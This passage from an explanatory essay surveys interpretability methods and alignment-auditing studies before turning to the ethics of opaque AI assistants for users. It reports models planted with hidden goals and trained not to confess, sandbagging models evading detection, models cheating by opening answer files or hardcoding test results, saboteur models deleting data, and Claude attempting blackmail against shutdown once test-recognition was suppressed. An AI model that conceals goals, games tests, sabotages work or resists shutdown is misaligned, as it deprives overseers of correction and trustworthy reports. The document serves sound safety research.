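Menadue could not check Claude's account of its own bias, but Anthropic's engineers can record every number, called an activation, that Claude computes while it writes a reply. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, activations depend on the text. A model calculates in successive stages called layers, and for each token, every layer passes a list of thousands of activations to the next.

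Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls this mechanistic interpretability, to distinguish it from explaining a model by its predictions on particular tasks. Nobody can make sense of the raw numbers, so each main method reduces them to something a person can read and then test.

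### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that engineers train on activations to detect one thing they have chosen in advance. Suppose the developer of the hotel assistant wonders whether the model registers that a hotel belongs to a partner chain. Its engineers could collect a thousand passages, half of them about partner hotels, and record the activations where the hotel's name appears. They would then train the probe to tell the two halves apart. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

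p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, h = (2, 1), and training had produced w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The estimated probability of a partner hotel would then be about 82 per cent.

A probe that does well on hotels it wasn't trained on shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to rank hotels. Similarly, a travel agent may know the colour of every hotel's front door without ever recommending a hotel because of it.

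To find out, engineers shift the activations for an independent hotel along the probe's direction w, so that the later layers receive a pattern closer to that of a partner hotel, and check whether the hotel rises in the list. They also need to try a shift of the same size in a random direction, because any large disturbance may change the answer.

Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire described a way to use them in training as well. Its researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded right answers, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire says that using signals from probes in the reward sharply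 reduces such cheating, but so far it has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest. As with scoring the chain of thought, there is a risk that the model might learn to cheat in ways the probe misses.

Probes can also be hard to trust. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of researchers looked for models that another team had built to underperform on purpose. The first team found probes promising, but had so much trouble interpreting, calibrating and validating them that it lost confidence in the results.

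### Sparse autoencoders

Probes detect only what someone thought to look for, so a developer who wants to discover unsuspected tendencies needs a way to list what the activations contain.

Reading the activations one by one doesn't work well, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think this is because a model represents more concepts than it has activations. On this view, each concept is a direction, meaning a pattern across many activations, and only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that engineers train on a large number of recorded activations to recover those directions, which they call features. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum:

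h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the learned directions, b is a fixed offset, and each f gives the strength of one feature, which is never negative. There are many more features than activations, but training pushes almost all the f's to zero. It does this by making the following cost as small as possible, where ĥ is the rewritten version of h:

cost = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the error in the rewriting. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets the price.

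A toy version has two activations and three features, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let b = 0 and λ = 0.1, and suppose the model has produced h = (1.25, 1.6). The autoencoder could reproduce h exactly by using d₁ at strength 1.25 and d₂ at strength 1.6, for a total loss of 0.1 × 2.85 = 0.285. Or it could use d₃ alone at strength 2, which gives (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is then 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.2, for a total loss of 0.2025. Training favours the second answer because its loss is lower, even though it leaves 0.05 of the first activation unexplained.

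The autoencoder doesn't label d₃, so researchers read the passages in which the feature is strongest and choose a label, such as "familiar hotel chains". The label is a guess, and they test it by turning the feature down to zero, or up, while the model runs. If removing the feature moves the independent hotel across the road up the list, then the feature was affecting the ranking, even if the label is inaccurate.

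### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show which ones led to the answer. An attribution graph tries to trace this for one reply. Researchers first build a stand-in for the model that does much of its computation with readable features. They run the request through it and calculate how much each active feature contributed to the features in later layers, and finally to the output. To get each contribution, they multiply the feature's strength by the weight of the connection. If a "Lisbon" feature has strength 2 and a connection of 0.4 to the name of a certain hotel, it contributes 0.8. A "familiar hotel chains" feature with strength 3 and a connection of 0.5 to the same name contributes 1.5. The researchers drop the weak connections and draw the rest as a diagram with arrows.

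The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it on that model. Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 came from such graphs, and the researchers tested it by swapping a component in Claude itself.

A graph of the Lisbon reply could lead the developer to suspect, for example, that the chain's fame counted for more than the price. But each graph covers only one reply. To find a goal, the developer would need graphs for many requests, and Anthropic's researchers failed to get a satisfying picture for most of the requests they tried.

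### A goal planted on purpose

An alignment audit may combine all these methods with ordinary conversation. Nobody has a complete list of the model's problems to check the results against, so when auditors find nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find or they missed it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues got round this by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it. They made the variant of Claude that was reluctant to reveal its goal when asked. They trained it on the claim that reward models share a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate and for answers that recommend bottled water. The variant also learned to write whatever such a reward model would score highly, and to conceal this from users. A user might notice chocolate in a banana bread recipe, but to find the goal,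 investigators had to work out what connected this to other behaviours, such as recommending bottled water.

Four teams searched a model for a goal that Marks and his colleagues had planted in it, without knowing what the goal was. The exercise compared auditors who could study the model's internals with auditors who could only feed it text and read the results. Three of the four teams found the goal. That is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample, and none of them can repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

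In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described a language-model agent that could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data. The agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and its usual mistake was to fixate on its first idea. Because researchers can start fresh agents as often as they like, they also ran many in parallel and combined the findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to finding the goal. In one run, the agent used the tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking. Anthropic cautions that it developed the agent on this same auditing game, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

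Another agent held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, though a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts. A further agent built a test for a behaviour that researchers had named. In 88 per cent of runs, its test correctly separated the models that had the behaviour from those that did not.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

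A tool that finds one hidden goal may not find others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 different behaviours in the models for *AuditBench*. One model flatters everybody, another slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats other people normally. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

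Before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed about 51 per cent of the time on prompts the researchers had kept aside, and models trained on conversations about 9 per cent. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent. So further training can largely suppress a model's ability to describe its own tendencies without removing the tendencies themselves.

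The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
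| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus replies after a push towards "honesty" in the activations | 22.3% |

The best tools all work from text alone. They work by taking the model out of its usual assistant role, in which it has learned not to reveal its hidden behaviour. For instance, when asked to write the user's messages, the model that favoured Anthropic researchers kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated these users with how it treated others.

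Tools that read the activations did worse. Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped but gave little overall benefit on any type of model. In one group of 16 investigations, the agent found a bias against AI regulation once by conversation alone, eight times with an autoencoder's features, and 15 times with a helper that supplied opening words. Pushing the models towards honesty did harm because they admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

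Reading a feature correctly wasn't always enough to find a model's hidden behavior either. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder produced a closely related feature, about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easier than thinking of the right one among so many.

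The agent had most trouble with models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even these rates overstate how useful the agent would be in practice, because a company that received ten guesses about a real assistant wouldn't know which, if any, was right.

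### What a person adds

A later test came closer to what a company does before a release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor then held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to say which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

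The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, sometimes stating the aim explicitly, but these few notes were easy to miss among thousands of others about milder oddities. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

This game was easier than the earlier ones in an important respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The harmless versions made it harder, because they misbehaved more than the Claude that Anthropic sells. If the saboteurs had been compared with that version instead, their scores alone would have been enough to identify them.

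### Words the model doesn't write

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces words directly, so that nobody has to guess at labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It takes the activations in a middle layer and ranks the words that they make the model more likely to write, either next or later on. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

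s = U · J · h

Here h is the list of activations, and U is the model's fixed table for converting the last layer's activations into a score for each word. J measures how much each activation in the last layer changes when one in the middle layer changes slightly. Because the researchers averaged J over a thousand texts, a high score reflects a general readiness to use a word rather than something peculiar to one passage.

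The words that rank highest inside the model often appear nowhere in the conversation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Before Claude answers 8, "spider" ranks high in its middle layers. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6.

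The name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small channel that many parts of the brain can read. The researchers claim that something in Claude plays a similar role, but they take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. The patterns that the lens can read account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they strongly affect what Claude reports. In one experiment, Claude had to think of an item in a category and name it, and the researchers tried to substitute another item. When they changed only the part of the concept that the lens reads, the new item reached Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they changed only the rest.

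The researchers also tried the lens on the model with the hidden liking for chocolate and bottled water. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" In a version without the hidden goal, neither word appeared there for any question. But the researchers already knew the goal, so they knew which two words to count. Most of the neighbouring words were ones like "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An auditor who didn't know the goal might have overlooked "reward" among them, or not known what to make of it.

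Another of their experiments matters for any developer that relies on trial requests. Anthropic has a staged scenario in which Claude reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" ranked high while it was reading, and in 71 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for those words and similar ones, that figure fell to 3 per cent, and Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs it still refused, on the ground that blackmail is wrong. But some of its good conduct had depended on recognising the test, and a developer could not have learned this by only counting replies.

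The lens handles only concepts that fit into a single token, although the researchers are working on extensions. More importantly, much of what a model does never passes through the patterns the lens reads. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those patterns while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might run automatically in the same way. A preference for familiar hotel chains, which a model could pick up from thousands of travel articles, seems like the kind of behaviour that could do so.

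### Planted goals and natural ones

These success rates come from goals that researchers planted, but a company wants to find goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to expect these to be harder to find. They planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A tendency that emerged gradually over months of training may be spread more thinly through the model. Training on documents may also leave traces that a natural tendency wouldn't, and the best tool in their tests did particularly well on models trained that way.

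Other differences point the opposite way. Nobody trained GPT-4o to deny that it flattered people, whereas the models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess. Some planted behaviours appear only in rare conditions, but a tendency that affects ordinary users has to appear in ordinary conversations. Auditors have also found tendencies that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its conversational agent found several in Claude Opus 4 before release, including what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards mystical themes. Anthropic can't say what share of Claude's real tendencies the agent found.

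The best evidence would come from blind tests in which auditors look for goals that developers have already discovered in some other way. The reward behind the goblins would suit such a test, because OpenAI knows the cause and has the older models. An auditor who identified that cause from the model alone would have shown much more than one who found a planted fondness for chocolate.

### Who can use the tools

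The traveller can't use any of these methods on a commercial assistant. Probes, autoencoders and the Jacobian lens need the model's activations, which providers of closed assistants don't release. Even the text-only methods that did best in *AuditBench* need more control than a chat window gives, because the auditor has to remove the conversation format or write the beginning of the assistant's reply.

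Professional auditors aren't much better placed. They generally get only text access to models before release, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), although researchers have called for more. If the results from *AuditBench* are typical, this restriction matters less than one might expect, because text-only tools outperformed the other tools there. It matters more if a model can convincingly imitate one that isn't deceptive. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, models that underperformed on purpose escaped text-only detection by imitating weaker models.

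When an assistant's weights are open, people outside the company that built it can look inside it too. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens and helped set up a public demonstration on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains a small example step by step.

### Could a developer list its assistant's goals?

A complete list would require a nearly full account of the model, and the teams best placed to produce one have turned to narrower work. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully. He says that safety work needs help now, partly because newer models can do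 more of their reasoning without writing it down, but he doesn't say that the old aim is impossible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier versions. Anthropic's interpretability team also investigates incidents, which often means working out what drove a model's decision at a particular moment.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far off a full account is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that neural networks look opaque mainly because the tools have been poor. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron (a single unit) in an image model that responded to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. It also responded to cats and pool tables, and all of these are pointy, so its responses were less arbitrary than they first looked. In 2023 he could interpret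 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

If that holds for the whole model, about 92,000 of its 307,200 neurons are still unexplained. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has a more basic objection, which is that a neuron whose main meaning is known may also do something else in combination with others. The pointy-object neuron could play a part in a plan that has nothing to do with pointy objects. Current commercial models also have millions of neurons, and nobody has shown that Cammarata's approach works on them.

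A developer could still draw up a list from audits, but it would probably be incomplete. Suppose an assistant has five unsuspected tendencies, and an audit has a 58 per cent chance of finding each, the best average success rate in *AuditBench*. If the chances are independent, the audit would find all five only about 7 per cent of the time (0.58⁵). It would usually find two, three or four, and the developer couldn't tell how many were missing.

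Checking for a tendency that somebody has already named is much easier than finding an unknown one, which is why Anthropic's test-building agent did so much better than its investigator. A developer that suspects its assistant of favouring partner hotels can compare hundreds of replies, search the training data for praise of those hotels, train a probe for partnership and see whether shifting the activations changes the ranking. But somebody at the company has to suspect this first, or take a user's suspicion seriously enough to look.

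## Whether opacity wrongs the user

Suppose nobody at the company checks whether the assistant favours partner hotels. The traveller books one in Lisbon and never finds out either. She may have lost something, perhaps twenty euros or a better view, but a loss isn't always a wrong. Rain could also spoil part of her holiday without anyone wronging her. To have a complaint against the company, she needs to show that it owed her something. One possibility is respect for her autonomy, meaning her ability to run her life by her own goals and judgement.

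### The argument from autonomy

1. When a user delegates a task to an assistant, it makes choices that she would otherwise have made herself.
2. Delegation respects her autonomy only if she can know what the assistant works towards.
3. Inherent opacity prevents her from knowing this about a trained assistant.
4. So a company that offers her one wrongs her, or at least puts her at risk.

People who delegate a task tend to hand over more choices than they expect. Hendrix (2024), in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, interviewed the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worked with Gabriel on *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Vallor imagines a user who asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table, then makes 50 more reservations under invented names so that the room will be empty. The user chose only the goal and asked for nothing improper, but the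 method the assistant chose loses the restaurant an evening's business and keeps other couples from getting a table.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, explains why people need to know how automated decisions about them are made. He considers a system opaque to someone to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp what causes its results and how changing those causes would change them. A job applicant who learns that she was rejected because of weak references can find better referees. If the employer's software gives no reasons, she doesn't know what to change. Vaassen argues that she loses this control even if the software is accurate and fair. Restoring it doesn't take much knowledge, since people can understand what a volume control does without understanding the mechanism behind it.

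He is writing about software that makes life-changing decisions about people, such as who gets a job or pays an enormous insurance premium. The traveller only gets advice, which she can ignore. But she can't choose a hotel that the assistant left off its list unless she finds it herself, and she asked the assistant so that she wouldn't have to. The difference in stakes is bigger, because her life plans don't depend on a three-night stay in Lisbon. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to use assistants as counsellors too, and to consult them when choosing life goals. A hidden tendency could do much more damage in those uses.

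People delegate even serious matters without full knowledge. Someone selling a flat doesn't know everything her estate agent wants, but she knows that he wants his commission soon, and she allows for this when he urges her to accept a low offer. Respect for her autonomy plausibly requires only that she be able to know enough to decide how far to rely on him.

If so, inherent opacity does less harm than argued, because a company can test for a named bias and publish the result. If it hasn't tested, or has tested but hasn't published the result, the company is responsible for the traveller's ignorance. Inherent opacity explains only the uncertainty about tendencies that nobody has thought to test for.

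### Consent to the unknown

A user who accepts the terms of service agrees to use the assistant, but she can hardly agree to goals that nobody has told her about. Nobody can give her a full list of those goals, but consent doesn't seem to require one, since people consent to taking a new job without knowing everything that will follow from it. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) trace the common claim that informed consent is dead in the digital era to a rigid understanding of what consent involves. They defend a right to explanation on the basis of trust.

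The standard for consent to surgery is less rigid. No surgeon can foresee every consequence of an operation, but a patient can still consent if the surgeon tells her the known risks and what remains uncertain. Similarly, without any progress in interpretability, an assistant's maker could state that it has tested hotel recommendations for commission bias, has not tested them for a preference for famous chains, and cannot rule out other tendencies.

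If the company invites her to rely on the assistant without telling her this, it exposes her to a risk she hasn't accepted. That wrongs her even if the assistant turns out to be unbiased, though the wrong is small in the case of a hotel.

### Whom the assistant serves

So far the traveller's question has been whether the assistant works for her, as if the answer had to be yes or no. Gabriel and colleagues think that four parties are involved: the assistant itself, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned, in their account, if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. They name six ways this can happen:

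- the assistant gains at the user's expense
- the assistant gains at society's expense
- the user gains at society's expense, as in Vallor's restaurant
- the developer gains at the user's expense, as when commission decides the ranking
- the developer gains at society's expense
- society gains at the user's expense, for example through needless limits on her freedom in the name of national security

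They add cases where the assistant harms the user or society and none of the others benefits, such as an ordinary malfunction.

The word "disproportionately" matters because an assistant can put society before the user without wronging her, as when it refuses to help build a bomb. Deciding what is proportionate requires principles that people with different outlooks could endorse. Gabriel and colleagues want these principles to come from a fair public process, but at present developers mostly choose them privately.

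An assistant may balance several interests rather than pursue a single goal, which complicates the demand that users know what it works towards. If the traveller learned that her assistant gave some weight to commission, she would still need to know whether that weight was enough to move a hotel from tenth place to ninth or from tenth to first.

### A right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the demand for explanations a more political basis in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero goes through a criminal process without learning the charge or the rules. She compares his situation to that of teachers in Washington, D.C. The city used a complex, proprietary model to judge their performance and help decide whom to fire, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results.

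She argues that a claim counts as a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a threat, nothing else protects that interest as well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes.

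For Vredenburgh, the right to an explanation applies only to hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, or can avoid only by giving up important benefits. A travel assistant isn't one of these, because the traveller can close it and open a map. But if a welfare office made applicants deal with an assistant, or an employer accepted applications only through one, the applicants would have a right to an explanation from the office or the employer.

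Even then, the right wouldn't require anyone to read the weights. Vredenburgh asks for a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them. One of her examples is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. It wrongly sent debt notices to people with seasonal work, who had earned nothing in some of the fortnights when they claimed benefits. Anyone who knows the method can see the mistake without looking at the code. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) notes that she accepts somewhat inaccurate simplifications but demands clearer explanations and expert help when a decision distributes harms or entitlements.

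Vredenburgh's argument therefore counts more against secrecy than against inherent opacity. It would count against an opaque model only if nobody could produce a roughly true summary of the model's rules. Researchers can compare a welfare system's answers with those of a simpler model because the system answers one question over and over. A summary is harder to produce for a general assistant, which answers almost any question. The behaviour document that companies offer as a summary describes how they intend the assistant to behave, not necessarily how it does.

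*No right to an explanation* rejects even this limited right, denying that people are owed an explanation in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. If that is correct, the traveller can't appeal to a general right, but she may still have a complaint about how the company invited her trust. Seth Lazar's argument, summarised in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, concerns power over many people at once. He holds that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. The traveller has little at stake, but an assistant that ranks hotels for millions of people affects which hotels survive, and Lazar's requirement might apply to that power.

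### Whether people are any clearer

Human advisers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, cite a researcher who says that much human decision-making rests on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person has a better chance of a loan than a dishevelled one. People are often wrong about their own motives, and they invent reasons afterwards. Yet we accept practical reasons from a loan officer, such as "her income is too low", without asking how the officer's brain produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think similar reasons should be enough from a machine. They support a legal right to explanation but object to versions that ask for a system's inner workings.

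Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true, because finding that loan officers are as opaque as software might be a reason to ask loan officers to be more transparent.

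Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Someone explaining the crash with ordinary practical reasons could say that the plane's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation fits what happened, but to prevent the next crash, an engineer also has to know that the system relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people have more responsibility for what an algorithm does, because they can redesign it but can't rewire a brain, and so should by default hold it to a higher standard. They allow that other considerations can override this default, such as the prospect of a breakthrough that only an opaque system could achieve.

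Günther and Kasirzadeh's claim that we can design algorithms as we like suits a stability system better than a language model. OpenAI, for example, had trouble getting rid of unwanted mentions of goblins in its models' answers. But engineers can do many things to an assistant that nobody can do to a human concierge. They can give it the same request 400 times with no memory of the earlier ones, alter its activations while it answers, or compare it with last month's version. Günther and Kasirzadeh also point out that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. If the standard is whatever transparency is feasible at a reasonable cost, assistants should be more transparent than concierges.

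The comparison with people also leaves out how much we know about what people want. Vaassen observes that when a hiring committee explains its choice, the explanation refers to its members' beliefs and their goal of finding the right candidate. A hotel guest likewise knows that a concierge wants wages, tips and a quiet shift, and can guess how a bribe would affect his advice. She can't assume any of this about an assistant, even one that sounds like a concierge. Zerilli and colleagues take their idea of practical reasons from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks it legitimate to explain a system by its "beliefs" and "desires" only when this reliably predicts its behaviour. The explanation that GPT-4o "wants to help" predicted its answers badly during the week when it flattered everyone.

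However, Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, whose research Emma Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, suggest that people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque humans because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. A guest may likewise be overconfident in her reading of the concierge.

### Good at what?

A user might care only whether an assistant works, not how. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends a similar attitude in medicine, where doctors rely on many treatments whose mechanisms they don't fully understand, such as general anaesthesia. Patients are right to accept anaesthesia because it has a good record, and a fully explained treatment with a worse record would be a poor substitute.

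A track record shows success at something specific. With treatments it is usually clear what that is, but with AI systems it can be less clear. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone who wants to adopt an animal only if it is a dog. She can't see the animal and has to rely on an AI system, which its sellers say has a high success rate at telling wolf-like dogs from wolves. But every wolf in the pictures used to build the system stood in snow, so the system learned to look for snow. Its success rate holds for pictures like those, but it could dangerously mistake a wolf on a lawn for a dog.

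The same problem arises with hotels, even without any unusual cases. Suppose an assistant has made 100 bookings. In 92 of them, the guest got a clean room within her budget. In 50 of those 92, another hotel would have suited her better at the same price. And 70 of the 100 bookings went to partner hotels. These invented figures give three success rates from one record:

| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
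| Finding an acceptable room | 92% |
| Finding the best room for the price | 42% |
| Filling partner hotels | 70% |

If a traveller asks an assistant for the best room and hears only that 92 per cent of guests were satisfied, she doesn't learn how well the assistant did what she asked.

London's argument therefore works where everyone agrees on the goal and can check whether the assistant achieved it. An assistant that writes code can earn trust this way, because a programmer can run the code. An assistant's record counts for much less when it gives advice, because the user often can't find out whether she missed a better option. Companies also update assistants often, so part of the record may belong to a version that no longer exists.

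### Deferring to an expert

People can also rely on advice without checking it themselves. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that lay people constantly defer to reasoning they can't follow, as when they take a doctor's advice or leave home because a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane. This is reasonable and often the only responsible course. Ross thinks that calls for transparency in AI are mainly calls for trustworthiness, and that an opaque system may be acceptable if people can establish that it is trustworthy in some other way. She still takes the risks seriously. Her notion of harm includes missed opportunities, so it would cover the better room the traveller never heard about.

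Patients don't have to judge a doctor's trustworthiness alone, because institutions do most of the judging for them. Medical schools and licensing bodies keep out most incompetent people. Other doctors can follow a doctor's reasoning and give a second opinion. Some countries also make drug companies publish what they pay doctors, which bears on whose interests a doctor serves, since even an excellent cardiologist might have a financial reason to prefer one pill.

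Researchers test assistants on medical and legal questions, which is something like the exams doctors take, but there is far less evidence of whose interests assistants serve. A user can get a second opinion from another company's assistant, but if both learned from the same web pages, they may both favour the same famous hotels. And because of inherent opacity, no expert can follow an assistant's reasoning as one doctor follows another's. Outside auditors could make up for some of this by testing assistants for conflicts of interest and publishing the results. Without such checks, a user who defers to an assistant on matters where its maker might gain isn't in the same position as a patient who defers to a doctor.

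### Judgement in place of insight

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that a user's good judgement can make up for much of what opacity hides. The paper compares an experienced operator to an animal handler, who can't inspect the animal's mind but has learned from small cues what it is likely to do. Part of training an operator is letting her get to know the system, much as she would a new colleague.

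Wood and Rebera mostly have soldiers in mind, and they treat judgement as a resource that can run out. In their main example, a commander can handle the present threat but expects that another front would exhaust her. If her staff are equally stretched and more predictable systems can't relieve her enough, she may be right to hand some tasks to an opaque one. But they think that, all else being equal, people should not deploy opaque systems, and that no one should deploy a system without at least a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make.

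By that standard, many people who use chatbots shouldn't be using them, at least for anything important. They have had no training. A handler can learn from experience because he can see when a dog has followed the wrong scent, but chatbot users may not, because they tend to miss being steered toward sponsored options and to prefer flattering answers.

Wood and Rebera's view suits professionals better than it suits the traveller. A travel agent who knows Lisbon would notice that a good hotel was missing from the list, and would hear from clients when they came home. The traveller is more like the tired commander, because she delegates to save her judgement for other things, and checking the assistant closely would defeat that purpose.

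### Two assistants that behave alike

According to these replies, opacity matters because it hides something else, such as a bias or a conflict of interest. We can test whether opacity matters in itself by comparing two imaginary assistants that would give the same answer to every possible request. Engineers can read one and explain each of its recommendations, but nobody can read the other, which is the one the company sells to the traveller.

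The user gets the same hotels at the same prices from either assistant, so the company hasn't given her worse advice. She seems to lack an explanation of the unreadable one's results, but if she knows that the two assistants always agree, an explanation of the readable one will also tell her in advance what would change those results. She can have all the practical benefits of transparency without anyone understanding the weights of the assistant she uses.

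Users don't necessarily need a readable assistant if someone can build a readable model that behaves the same way. Researchers already build simpler imitations of opaque systems, as Søgaard and Vredenburgh both note, but they can't check that an imitation matches the original on every possible request. The two might agree on 10,000 ordinary hotel searches and differ on one from a wheelchair user travelling with a dog. Careful testing can reduce this risk, but users of an unreadable assistant always bear some of it.

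Opacity may be a wrong in itself when someone uses an opaque system to exercise power over people, but for a user who can walk away, it is mainly a source of risk. Josef K., the hero of *The Trial*, would have a complaint about a process that gave no reasons even if its verdict were correct, because the court has power over him and he can't leave. Some people will feel that the traveller still lacks something because nobody can say why her assistant chose as it did, but few would feel that way about a list of hotels.

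### The concierge and the assistant

In another pair of cases, the advice is the same but its cause differs. The traveller arrives at a Lisbon hotel that has no rooms left. In the first case, the concierge recommends another hotel round the corner, which secretly pays him 20 euros for each guest he sends. In the second, her AI assistant recommends the same hotel because of a bias it picked up in training, which nobody intended. In both cases she pays the same price for the same room and misses the better one across the road.

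The concierge has clearly wronged her. He presents his advice as being for her sake and uses her trust to make money. If he had recommended the hotel because he honestly but mistakenly thought it was the best, she would have received bad advice, but he wouldn't have betrayed her. The biased assistant seems more like the honest concierge, because it has left her worse off without anyone using her.

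On Gabriel and colleagues' account, the assistant may still be misaligned, because misalignment depends on who benefits at whose expense. If the hotel pays the company commission, the assistant favours the developer over the user, although nobody planned it. If the hotel pays nothing, the case is closer to a malfunction that harms the user without benefiting the assistant, the developer or society. This is a sensible way to judge the assistant, but it doesn't settle whether the company has wronged the user.

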